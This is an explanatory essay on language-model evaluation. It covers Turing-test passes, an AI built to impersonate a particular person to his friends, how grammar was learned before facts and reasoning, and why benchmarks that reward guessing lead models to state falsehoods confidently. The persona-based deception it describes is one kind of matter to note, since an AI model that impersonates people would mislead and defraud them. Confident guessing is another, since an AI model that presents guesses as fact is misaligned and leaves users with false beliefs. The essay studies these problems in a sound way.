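Jones and Bergen wrote in 2024 that the Turing test probably gives neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of intelligence, and that a pass can at best make intelligence more probable. How much more probable depends on how often systems without the ability would also pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of generally competent systems would pass. If only 1% of other systems would, a pass is sixty times as likely from a competent system and is strong evidence of competence. If 40% of the others would, a pass is only 1.5 times as likely from a competent system and is weak evidence. The 1% figure was a reasonable guess in 1950, but it is probably far too low for models trained on human writing and given a good persona prompt.

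GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 could do many useful things, and their passes don't belong in the same class as the confusion of ELIZA's users. But an observer would need something other than the Turing test to judge their competence.

In UC San Diego's 2026 announcement, Bergen said the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The 73% pass rate suggests a qualification, because nothing could beat actual humans at a test of likeness to actual humans. The test measures how well a witness matches the judges' expectations of a human, and those expectations shift as people get used to AI. The more judges believe AI can do, the more often they will mistake a real person for a machine. Real people passed only 67% of the time in the 2024 test, which Jones and Bergen attribute to the judges' growing respect for machines.

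Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, gives the judge an even larger role. He compares the test to a television cooking contest, where the winner is whoever made the dish those judges liked best that day. He considers the Turing test a general kind of test rather than a single one, and thinks it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests with many judges. He distinguishes credulous judges, who are ordinary people having a friendly conversation, from incredulous ones, who are experts probing for weaknesses. He thinks language models have clearly won over the public but not the experts.

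This explains why competent people can look at the same model and disagree about whether it has passed. Rapaport goes further and holds that whether something is intelligent depends on the judge. That may be right for words like "intelligent", whose meaning depends heavily on how people use them, but it can't be right for general competence, because a judge's good impression doesn't make tax advice correct. Rapaport in effect agrees. He warns that people cannot trust what language models tell them, however intelligent the models seem, and he considers a pass irrelevant to whether people should take their output at face value.

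A pass is much better evidence of the ability to deceive, which Turing's argument treated only as a means. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Deception here means only that a judge ends up with a false belief, and the researchers' prompt supplied the plan. The win rates with a persona are therefore the relevant ones for misuse, since a fraudster can write a persona prompt too, while the rates without a persona are a better guide to what happens by default.

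In 2024 Jones and Bergen argued that their results probably set a lower limit on deception in ordinary life, where people aren't on the lookout for machines. This is convincing for a short text exchange with a stranger, but less so when the contact lasts for weeks, moves to a phone call or involves somebody the victim already knows.

Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. They connect this with the automation of jobs that consist largely of conversation. Their experiments support a narrow version of the claim, because the witnesses only had to seem human, whereas a customer-service worker also has to handle refunds correctly.

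### Standing in for a particular person

Wellyanto and colleagues built a harder test, the personal imitation game, in which the judge is a friend who knows how the person being imitated normally talks, rather than a stranger. Three people who know each other have up to ten minutes to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. One is the judge, one (the target) chats normally, and one tries to pass for the target. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic.

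The researchers first ran 30 rounds with only people, in ten groups. Judges identified their friend in 17 of them, or 57%, which could have happened by guessing. They relied mainly on word choice, typing habits, and signs of how organised or outgoing the writer was.

The researchers then built an impersonator of the paper's lead author, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without further training. Its prompt contained a description of his writing style, the results of a personality questionnaire and a 2,400-word autobiography. The system also searched an archive of about 434,000 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024 and added the passages closest to the current chat to the prompt. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, took part without knowing that an AI was involved.

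When the machine competed with a friend who was imitating the author, judges picked the machine in 7 rounds out of 10. When it competed with the author himself, they picked him in 13 out of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. Judges would have had to make the same choice in 9 rounds of 10, or 15 of 20, for statistical significance at the usual level. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the ranking (author, then machine, then friends) only as a hypothesis. In the rounds against the machine, the author was also conducting two conversations at once, which may have favoured the machine.

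The interviews afterwards may be more informative than the scores. The AI impersonator exaggerated the author's style, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It also agreed too readily. One friend called it incompetent and grew suspicious when it didn't object. Another friend recognized the real author when he mentioned a trip they had taken together to New Orleans. The impersonator saw the same exchange but didn't respond to the mention of the trip. When asked directly at the end, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI.

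A small study of one man, using a model that was already old by 2026, cannot settle how well machines can replace particular people. The rule against personal questions also excluded the obvious way to catch the impersonator. Still, the result fits other work that Wellyanto and colleagues describe. In a related test, acquaintances of a volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely he was to have written them, and current methods failed to fool them but did far better with strangers. Other researchers built "digital twins" of people from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they copied, so a twin might sound like someone but give different answers.

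## Why did grammar arrive before reasoning as models grew?

Language models learned to write grammatical sentences from much less text than they needed for facts, common sense or reasoning. The most likely reason is that nearly every sentence in the training text gives a model practice in grammar, while any particular fact or method of solving a problem turns up rarely. Researchers found this order by training similar models on different amounts of text and testing each one, which required a way to measure grammar separately from everything else a model knows.

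### Measuring grammar with pairs of sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test that most of this research uses. It consists of minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one detail, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla." BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set covers one point of English grammar. A program generated the sentences from templates that linguists wrote.

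A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each estimated from the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The table shows this calculation for the casserole pair, using illustrative figures and treating each word as one token.

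| Word | "These casseroles disgust Kayla." | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla." |
|---|---|---|
| These | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| casseroles | −11.0 | −11.0 |
| disgust / disgusts | −8.0 | −10.5 |
| Kayla | −12.0 | −12.2 |
| full stop | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | **−38.0** | **−40.7** |

The grammatical sentence has the higher total, so the model passes. The gap of 2.7 makes that sentence about 15 times as probable as the other (e^2.7 ≈ 15). Both are very improbable because people seldom write about casseroles disgusting Kayla, but this affects both equally. The method also works on a model that has only been pretrained, which might not give a sensible answer to a direct question about grammar.

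Guessing would score 50%. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set. Individual answers matched the linguists' labels 88.6% of the time, and the majority's choice matched them 96.4%. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scored 81.5%. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text, scored 61.2%.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) that BLiMP is easier than it looks. In the pairs on subject-verb agreement, for example, the verb always has to agree with the first noun, so a model could pass by following that rule without any grasp of sentence structure. They also found that 5-gram models did better than a small neural model on about a third of the 67 sets when both were trained on the same speech addressed to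 children. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rules people use, but better evidence that it prefers correct forms to incorrect ones, which is most of what grammatical writing requires.

### How much text each ability needed

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The paper tested 16 models in five ways. Twelve were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, with three models for each amount. The others were the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained models for comparison.

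Two of the methods examine the model's internal representations, the numbers it uses to represent each word. In classifier probing, researchers freeze the model and train a small separate program to predict grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from these numbers. If the program does much better with a trained model than with an untrained one, the trained model must encode that information. Minimum description length probing uses the same tasks but measures how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the representations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the program, so it reflects both whether the information is present and how easy it is to extract.

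The other three methods test what the model does. The first is BLiMP, which the researchers scored for RoBERTa by hiding each word of a sentence in turn and adding up the log-probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. The second is LAMA, a set of over 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements such as "You can use ___ to bathe your dog", where the model has to rank the right word above every other. For the third, the researchers trained each model further on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding that includes answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

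| Ability | How they measured it | When it improved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Classifier probing | 90% of the gain by about 10 million words |
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | BLiMP | Mostly between 1 million and 100 million words |
| Facts | LAMA | Fastest after 100 million words |
| Working out pronouns with common sense | Classifier probing on Winograd sentences | Mainly between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
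| Language-understanding tasks | SuperGLUE, after extra training | Fastest after 1 billion words on most tasks, and still rising at 30 billion |

With 100 million words of training data, the models scored within 9 points of people on BLiMP, and the next 29.9 billion words added only 6 points. The minimum description length results followed almost the same curve as ordinary probing, with most of the gain before 100 million words. Commonsense knowledge came much later. On the part of LAMA that tests it most directly, the share of blanks the model's top choice filled correctly rose by more than 5 percentage points between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

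Knowing more facts may explain part of the late improvement on SuperGLUE, but probably not all of it, because the overall LAMA curve was beginning to flatten between 1 billion and 30 billion words while the SuperGLUE curve was not. Zhang and colleagues leave open what else the models were learning. One possibility is that they were learning to rely on grammar. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa could extract many grammatical features after little training, but began to prefer them to superficial cues when generalising to new sentences only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. A model may therefore encode grammar long before using it to solve other problems.

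The figure of "billions of words" also depends on how developers train the model. An earlier study found that the model T5 did about as well on such tasks when trained on about 500 million tokens of text as on 34 billion. Its researchers kept the total amount of training fixed, so models given less text trained on it many times, whereas Zhang and colleagues stopped training when a model's predictions on unseen text stopped improving. Repetition may make up for some of the missing text, although T5 also had a different design and about twice as many parameters as the largest model Zhang and colleagues compared.

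In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found a similar order within a single training run. They trained RoBERTa from scratch, saved about 62 copies along the way and tested each one. Across the tests that used a small classifier to look for grammatical information, 97% of the improvement came in the first fifth of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of the run to reach 97% of its best score, and on some its score went up and down. Scores on many reasoning tests showed no lasting improvement. The model did no better than guessing when it had to say whether one object was larger or smaller than another. When it had to fill the blank in sentences such as "A chicken ___ has horns" with a word from "never" to "always", its best score came before training began.

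Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different kinds and amounts of text, and the order mostly held. Their reasoning results come from a small model that predates reasoning-trained models, so they are evidence about what models learned first in ordinary pretraining, not about what language models can learn.

### Why frequency matters

Zhang and colleagues explained in a 2020 preprint why models learned some parts of grammar sooner than others. Agreement usually links nearby words, and a large proportion of sentences contain several instances of it. Models made nearly all their progress on agreement as their training data grew from 1 million to 10 million words. Questions such as "Which bikes is John fixing?" are rarer and link words that are further apart, since "which bikes" is the object of "fixing". Models needed up to 100 million words to make most of their progress on these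 questions.

The same reasoning extends to facts and procedures. The table shows how many examples a model would see in three amounts of text. The frequencies are invented for illustration and based on 20 words per sentence.

| What the model could learn | Assumed frequency | 1 million words | 100 million words | 30 billion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Twice per sentence | 100,000 | 10 million | 3 billion |
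| Questions like "Which bikes is John fixing?" | 1 sentence in 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 15 million |
| A long division with every step written out | Once per 10 million words | 0.1 | 10 | 3,000 |
| The birthplace of a minor novelist | Once per 500 million words | 0.002 | 0.2 | 60 |

A training text of 100 million words contains 10 million examples of grammatical agreement but probably doesn't mention where the novelist was born. A model can't recall a fact that its training text doesn't contain, however well it learns.

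Pretraining adds to this effect because it reduces the total penalty for poor predictions, so a pattern matters in proportion to how often it comes up. Suppose that in 30 billion words, agreement comes up 3 billion times and learning it saves 0.5 of penalty each time, while a novelist's birthplace comes up 60 times and knowing it saves 5. Agreement then saves 1.5 billion in total and the birthplace saves 300, so a model with limited capacity has much more to gain from learning agreement. Examples of agreement also reinforce each other, because a model can apply what it learns about verbs from a sentence about dogs to a sentence about cats, but it can't work out one novelist's birthplace from another's.

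People rarely write down common sense, because everyone already knows it. Zhang and colleagues suggest in their preprint that people learn most of it from experience outside language, so a model that has only text needs far more words than a person hears. Reasoning is also hard to learn, partly because writers often give a conclusion without the steps that led to it. A model that has seen many worked divisions still has to carry out each step correctly on numbers it has never seen. Frequency probably explains why grammar came first, but it doesn't fully explain why reasoning was hard.

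### Small models and small corpora

If grammar needs little text, a small model trained on simple material should be able to write well. Eldan and Li tested this in *TinyStories* (2023). They trained very small models on a large collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written using only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a chatbot's model, wrote stories of several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. When GPT-4 graded these stories, scores for grammar levelled off at a smaller model size than scores for creativity or consistency with the plot.

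The amount of text alone cannot explain the order in which abilities appeared in *TinyStories*, because models of different sizes learned from the same stories. Keeping a plot consistent seems to require a larger model as well as more training. But the stories were deliberately simple and written by other language models, so the result does not show that a model this small could write fluently about the law or the news.

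The BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, set a stricter limit on training text, allowing competitors either 10 million or 100 million words of English. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers usually train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). More than half of the competition's text was transcribed or scripted speech, such as film subtitles, and about 40% came from sources meant or suitable for children.

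The winning entries used an improved model design and outscored Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, on the organisers' tests of grammar, language understanding and generalisation. This is strong evidence that a better design can replace a great deal of text, including on some tasks for which RoBERTa had needed billions of words. It doesn't mean that the winners knew as much as Llama 2, because their 100 million words of training text left out most of what people have written about any subject. Many competitors also tried ordering the text from easy to hard, but this mostly didn't help.

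Results from Romanian suggest that the amount of text a model needs to learn grammar depends on the language. In *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on captions from children's videos and found that accuracy on Romanian minimal pairs rose by about 9 points when the text grew from 1 million to 10 million words. With the larger amount, the better of their two designs scored 77%, compared with 96% for native speakers. Agreement was one of the weaker areas, although models learn it early in English. The frequency explanation would predict this, because Romanian has more forms that must agree, so each probably appears less often.

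### Grammar that more text did not teach

As of 2026, models trained on large amounts of text had not learned all of English grammar. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a small model of GPT-2's design on 10 billion tokens of web text. It averaged 80% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, but did much worse than guessing on some of the benchmark's 67 sets of sentence pairs. One set has pairs like "Every dog was there barking" and "There was every dog barking", where only the first counts as grammatical. The model chose correctly 23% of the time, the same as a model trained on 100 million tokens. The low score may partly reflect the test, since the correct sentence is itself odd.

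Another set has pairs like "It's himself that Carlos blamed" and "It's himself that blamed Carlos". The model improved on these early in training, then got worse, ending at 36% accuracy. Perhaps the model came to prefer the second, incorrect sentence because it resembles a common pattern ("It's Anna that blamed Carlos"), which the model learns increasingly well. Llama 3 70B, a much larger Meta model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 50% on the same set, which is no better than guessing.

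Renduchintala and Bhatia then tested whether the problem was a lack of examples. They took the nine sets on which a model trained on 100 million tokens scored below 50%. For each set, they replaced 1% of the training text with documents that another language model had written to include the construction it tested, which added about 3,000 relevant sentences. Accuracy rose substantially on eight of the nine. On the "himself" pairs, it rose from 37% to 79%, and just 30 or so examples raised it to 72%.

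This is the most direct evidence for the frequency explanation, because the researchers changed the number of examples while keeping the model's design and the amount of text the same. Some of the smaller gains are less certain. Adding synthetic documents without the target constructions still moved scores on individual sets by as much as 11 points, so a gain of 12 or 13 could be partly noise. The ninth set, in which a second noun close to the word "himself" misleads the model, did not improve. The experiment also covered only one small model.

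"Saturation" therefore describes the average score. A model can write fluently and still get rare constructions wrong, and readers will seldom notice because the model seldom uses them.

### Did reasoning appear suddenly?

Grammar improved gradually with more text, but some other abilities seemed to appear all at once in larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with numbers of a few digits until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy jumped. If this pattern were general, nobody could predict a larger model's abilities by extrapolating from smaller ones.

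Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10:

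| Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden leap when a task is scored all or nothing. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. It also reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

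Wei and colleagues had already judged this explanation incomplete, because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, which do not require a long exact answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is also all or nothing, since a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option until that option becomes the most likely. They make a convincing case that many jumps conceal gradual progress. But a person who needs the sum wants every digit to be right, so the leap in usefulness is real even when the underlying improvement is smooth. A smooth curve also helps with prediction only if someone knows which underlying quantity to measure and how high it has to go.

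Scoring could also exaggerate how far reasoning lagged behind grammar. A BLiMP item needs only one correct comparison, while an arithmetic answer may need ten correct tokens. But this cannot explain the whole lag. In the experiments on RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues scored commonsense pairs the same way as grammatical pairs, and common sense still came later and less steadily. Zhang and colleagues also used the same kind of probe for sentence structure and for Winograd sentences. The dispute over emergence is about whether reasoning improves abruptly or smoothly as models grow, and even smooth improvement can come later than improvement in grammar.

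### Are grammar and reasoning separate inside a model?

If the same parts of a network handled both grammar and reasoning, practice with one might help the other. In adults' brains, the two rely largely on different areas. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division in five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. They chose five tasks that test formal competence, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that test functional competence, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

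For each task, the researchers found the model's circuit, the smallest set of internal connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. To test a circuit for agreement, they gave the model "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the signals outside the circuit with those produced by "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred "are" to "is", the circuit was enough to choose the right verb. The circuits averaged between about 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

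The circuits overlapped little. The researchers divided the number of connections two circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. A single area for grammar, like the brain's language network, would have produced much more overlap among the formal tasks.

Hanna and colleagues then tested whether the circuit for one task could perform another. A score of 1 means the circuit did as well as the whole model, and 0 means it did no better than the altered input alone. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 across the two groups. When they repeated the analysis with whole components and with individual neurons instead of connections, the formal tasks again grouped together.

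Hanna and colleagues consider this second measure at least as informative because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, and they read the results as partial evidence of a division. That seems fair, but the division is weak. A circuit for one grammatical task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so grammar in these models looks more like a collection of loosely related skills than a single ability. This fits the BLiMP results, in which a model can master one construction and fail at another.

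The study is weaker evidence about reasoning. The method works best on tasks that a model already does well, so the functional tasks were simple ones with one-word answers. In the hardest, the model had to name a year later than a given one. The researchers also examined finished models, so their results cannot show whether the circuits for grammar formed earlier in training than the others.

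## Why do fluent models state falsehoods with confidence?

A language model can write a grammatical sentence about a novelist's birthplace even if its training text never mentioned where she was born. A plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

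Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, argue that pretraining produces confident falsehoods even when the training text contains no mistakes, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

### Good predictions, false statements

Pretraining rewards prediction, and a model that predicts text well also generates the kinds of statements people write, including claims about particular lunches and birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) discusses a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that writes whole sentences like this one will nearly always describe a lunch that never happened.

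The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if, when statements are grouped by the probability it gives them, each group's total probability matches its share of real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that gives a group too little probability can reduce its training loss by giving it more.

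Suppose a calibrated model has learned that a person exists but not his birthday. If all dates are equally likely, it gives each one a probability of 1/365, which accurately measures its uncertainty. But a program then draws one date and prints it as a plain statement, which is false 364 times out of 365. The model rarely writes "I don't know" instead because the text it learned from, such as obituaries, usually gives the date.

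### A lower bound on errors

Some models never err. One that always printed "I don't know" would be safe, and so would one that only copied sentences from error-free training text. Neither predicts new text well, though. To prove that good predictors must err, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them:

1. Make a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as the training text was, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Let *E* be the number of plausible errors and *V* the number of valid statements.
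2. Use the language model to take the test. Mark a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and "invalid" otherwise.
3. If the model marks an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/*E* and will write it that often. The same error counts for only 1/(2*E*) of the test, so the mistake is at least twice as large in writing.
4. If the model marks true statements as invalid, it has given them very low probabilities. A calibrated model must still give low-probability statements as much probability in total as real text does. The valid ones can take up at most *V*/*E* of this, so the rest goes to errors.

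Together these steps give the bound, in which δ measures how far the model is from calibration:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − *V*/*E* − δ

If a model has not learned a person's birthday, and real text always gives a date for him, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks every date invalid. It is right about the 364 wrong dates, which make up half the test, and wrong about the true date, which makes up the other half, so its error rate on the test is 1/2. There are two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", so the lower bound is 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate when it generates a date is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

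A model's overall error rate depends on how often people it knows nothing about come up. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 birthday notices, 200 of them about people who appear only once. If you remove one notice at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not mention that person. A new notice is much like the removed one, so about 20% of new notices should be about people the model knows nothing about. A calibrated model would get the date wrong about 20% of the time.

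For birthdays, the exact bound is the share of one-off facts minus the sum of 2/364, δ and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. If that share is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 19% for a billion examples and 8% for a million. For a thousand it is below zero, so it is uninformative. It is also uninformative about the capitals of countries, almost all of which appear many times, and models rarely get those wrong.

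### Why the wording gives no warning

A model gets far more practice in grammar than in any one fact, so it can write "He was born on 3 July" just as grammatically when the date is invented as when it is real. The theory likewise predicts few errors in spelling, grammar and politeness, and many in birthdays.

Older models wrote badly, which made their errors less plausible than those of fluent models. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word, yet hallucination was not a major problem for them because they mostly produced gibberish.

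People often show doubt by being vague, such as by saying "sometime in autumn" instead of "30 September". A model's uncertainty is in its probabilities, which the reader doesn't see. Post-training can also remove verbal hedges. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, and that models trained on their ratings inherit the preference. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) observes that confident errors are especially hard to notice for users without expertise in the subject.

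Asking the same question again gives a better warning that a model may be wrong. When asked repeatedly for one person's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in the same confident format, which showed that it was guessing. Researchers have also found signals in models' internal activity that help predict whether an answer is right.

### How grading rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but it does so only to some extent. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining guessing on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly. On average, it would score 10 points by guessing and none by declining to answer, even though guessing would produce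 about 90 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. Its grading instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release, so even a good separate test of hallucination may have little influence.

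The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when it is more than *t* likely to be right, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average score for a guess:

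| Required confidence *t* | Penalty | 10% chance of being right | 60% chance | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The American SAT exam used to deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding similar penalties to the main benchmarks and stating the rule in each question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does.

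### Measured rates

In April 2025 OpenAI published results for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that draws on publicly available facts. According to a table reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), o3 hallucinated at a rate of 33% and o4-mini at 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also had more correct answers, 59% against o1's 47%. If these are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. On that reading, about 36% of the answers o3 gave were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's, so answering more often explains only part of the increase. Willison noted that OpenAI had shared few details of this internal test, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

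How often a model states falsehoods depends heavily on how often it declines to answer. In the peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two models on SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 factual questions with short answers. They found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left 63.2% unanswered. When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The two had learned about the same number of answers, but o4-mini guessed much more often by default.

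Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four stronger models. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system gave no answer. The figures below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
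| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's share of right answers. A developer who adopted it would therefore see their model drop in a ranking based on accuracy alone.

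The best independent figures for newer models come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including partly right and missing ones, so a rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of all answers were false. The table combines these measures and includes the wrong and unanswered shares calculated from them. The row for GPT-5.5 comes from an April 2026 edition with an older set of questions, so it is only roughly comparable.

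| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but it gave over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Fable scores 46 to Carbon's 54 when each wrong answer loses one point, and about 2 to Carbon's 45 when it loses three.

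Hallucination rates have fallen among the top-ranked models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate among the top-ranked models, at 4%. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. In the September 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B. That model is very small, so it can't have learned many of the answers and must have declined most of the questions.

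### How much the theory explains

The mathematical results depend on strong assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's bound rules nothing out once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable individual facts are. Their simplest bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that ratio is 1/364, so this removes 82 percentage points and the bound rules out almost nothing. The 2025 version subtracts only 2/364, but it assumes that every date is equally likely and independent of everything else the model has learned.

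Both bounds apply to calibrated models, and post-training makes models less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues do not claim that hallucination is inevitable. They note that a program would never hallucinate if it had a database of answers and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says hallucination is avoidable because a model can decline to answer. The theorem therefore explains where the errors come from but can't predict how many a finished chatbot will make. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

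Invented references are harder to explain. In one well-known incident, lawyers paid a $5,000 fine after submitting legal research that cited court cases a chatbot had made up. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on publishers' sites and in other works' references, so by Kalai and Vempala's own account there is no statistical reason for models to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. The later papers suggest that models represent some kinds of information badly, which would also explain mistakes in counting letters. This is plausible, but it could explain almost any error, so it is little help in predicting which ones models will make.

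The claim about grading has mixed support. GPT-5-mini went from declining most questions to guessing on nearly all of them when its instructions changed, so its guessing clearly responds to stated incentives. But when Kalai and colleagues stated penalties of 3 or 9 points in the questions, all four of the stronger models scored below zero without the agreement check, which is worse than answering "I don't know" every time. Stating the penalty for an error is not enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right.

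Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-5-mini show that developers can train models to decline many questions even though most major benchmarks still reward guesses. Grading is probably one of several causes of confident falsehoods. A better scoring rule would remove a reason to guess, but it would not teach a model to recognize when it is guessing.

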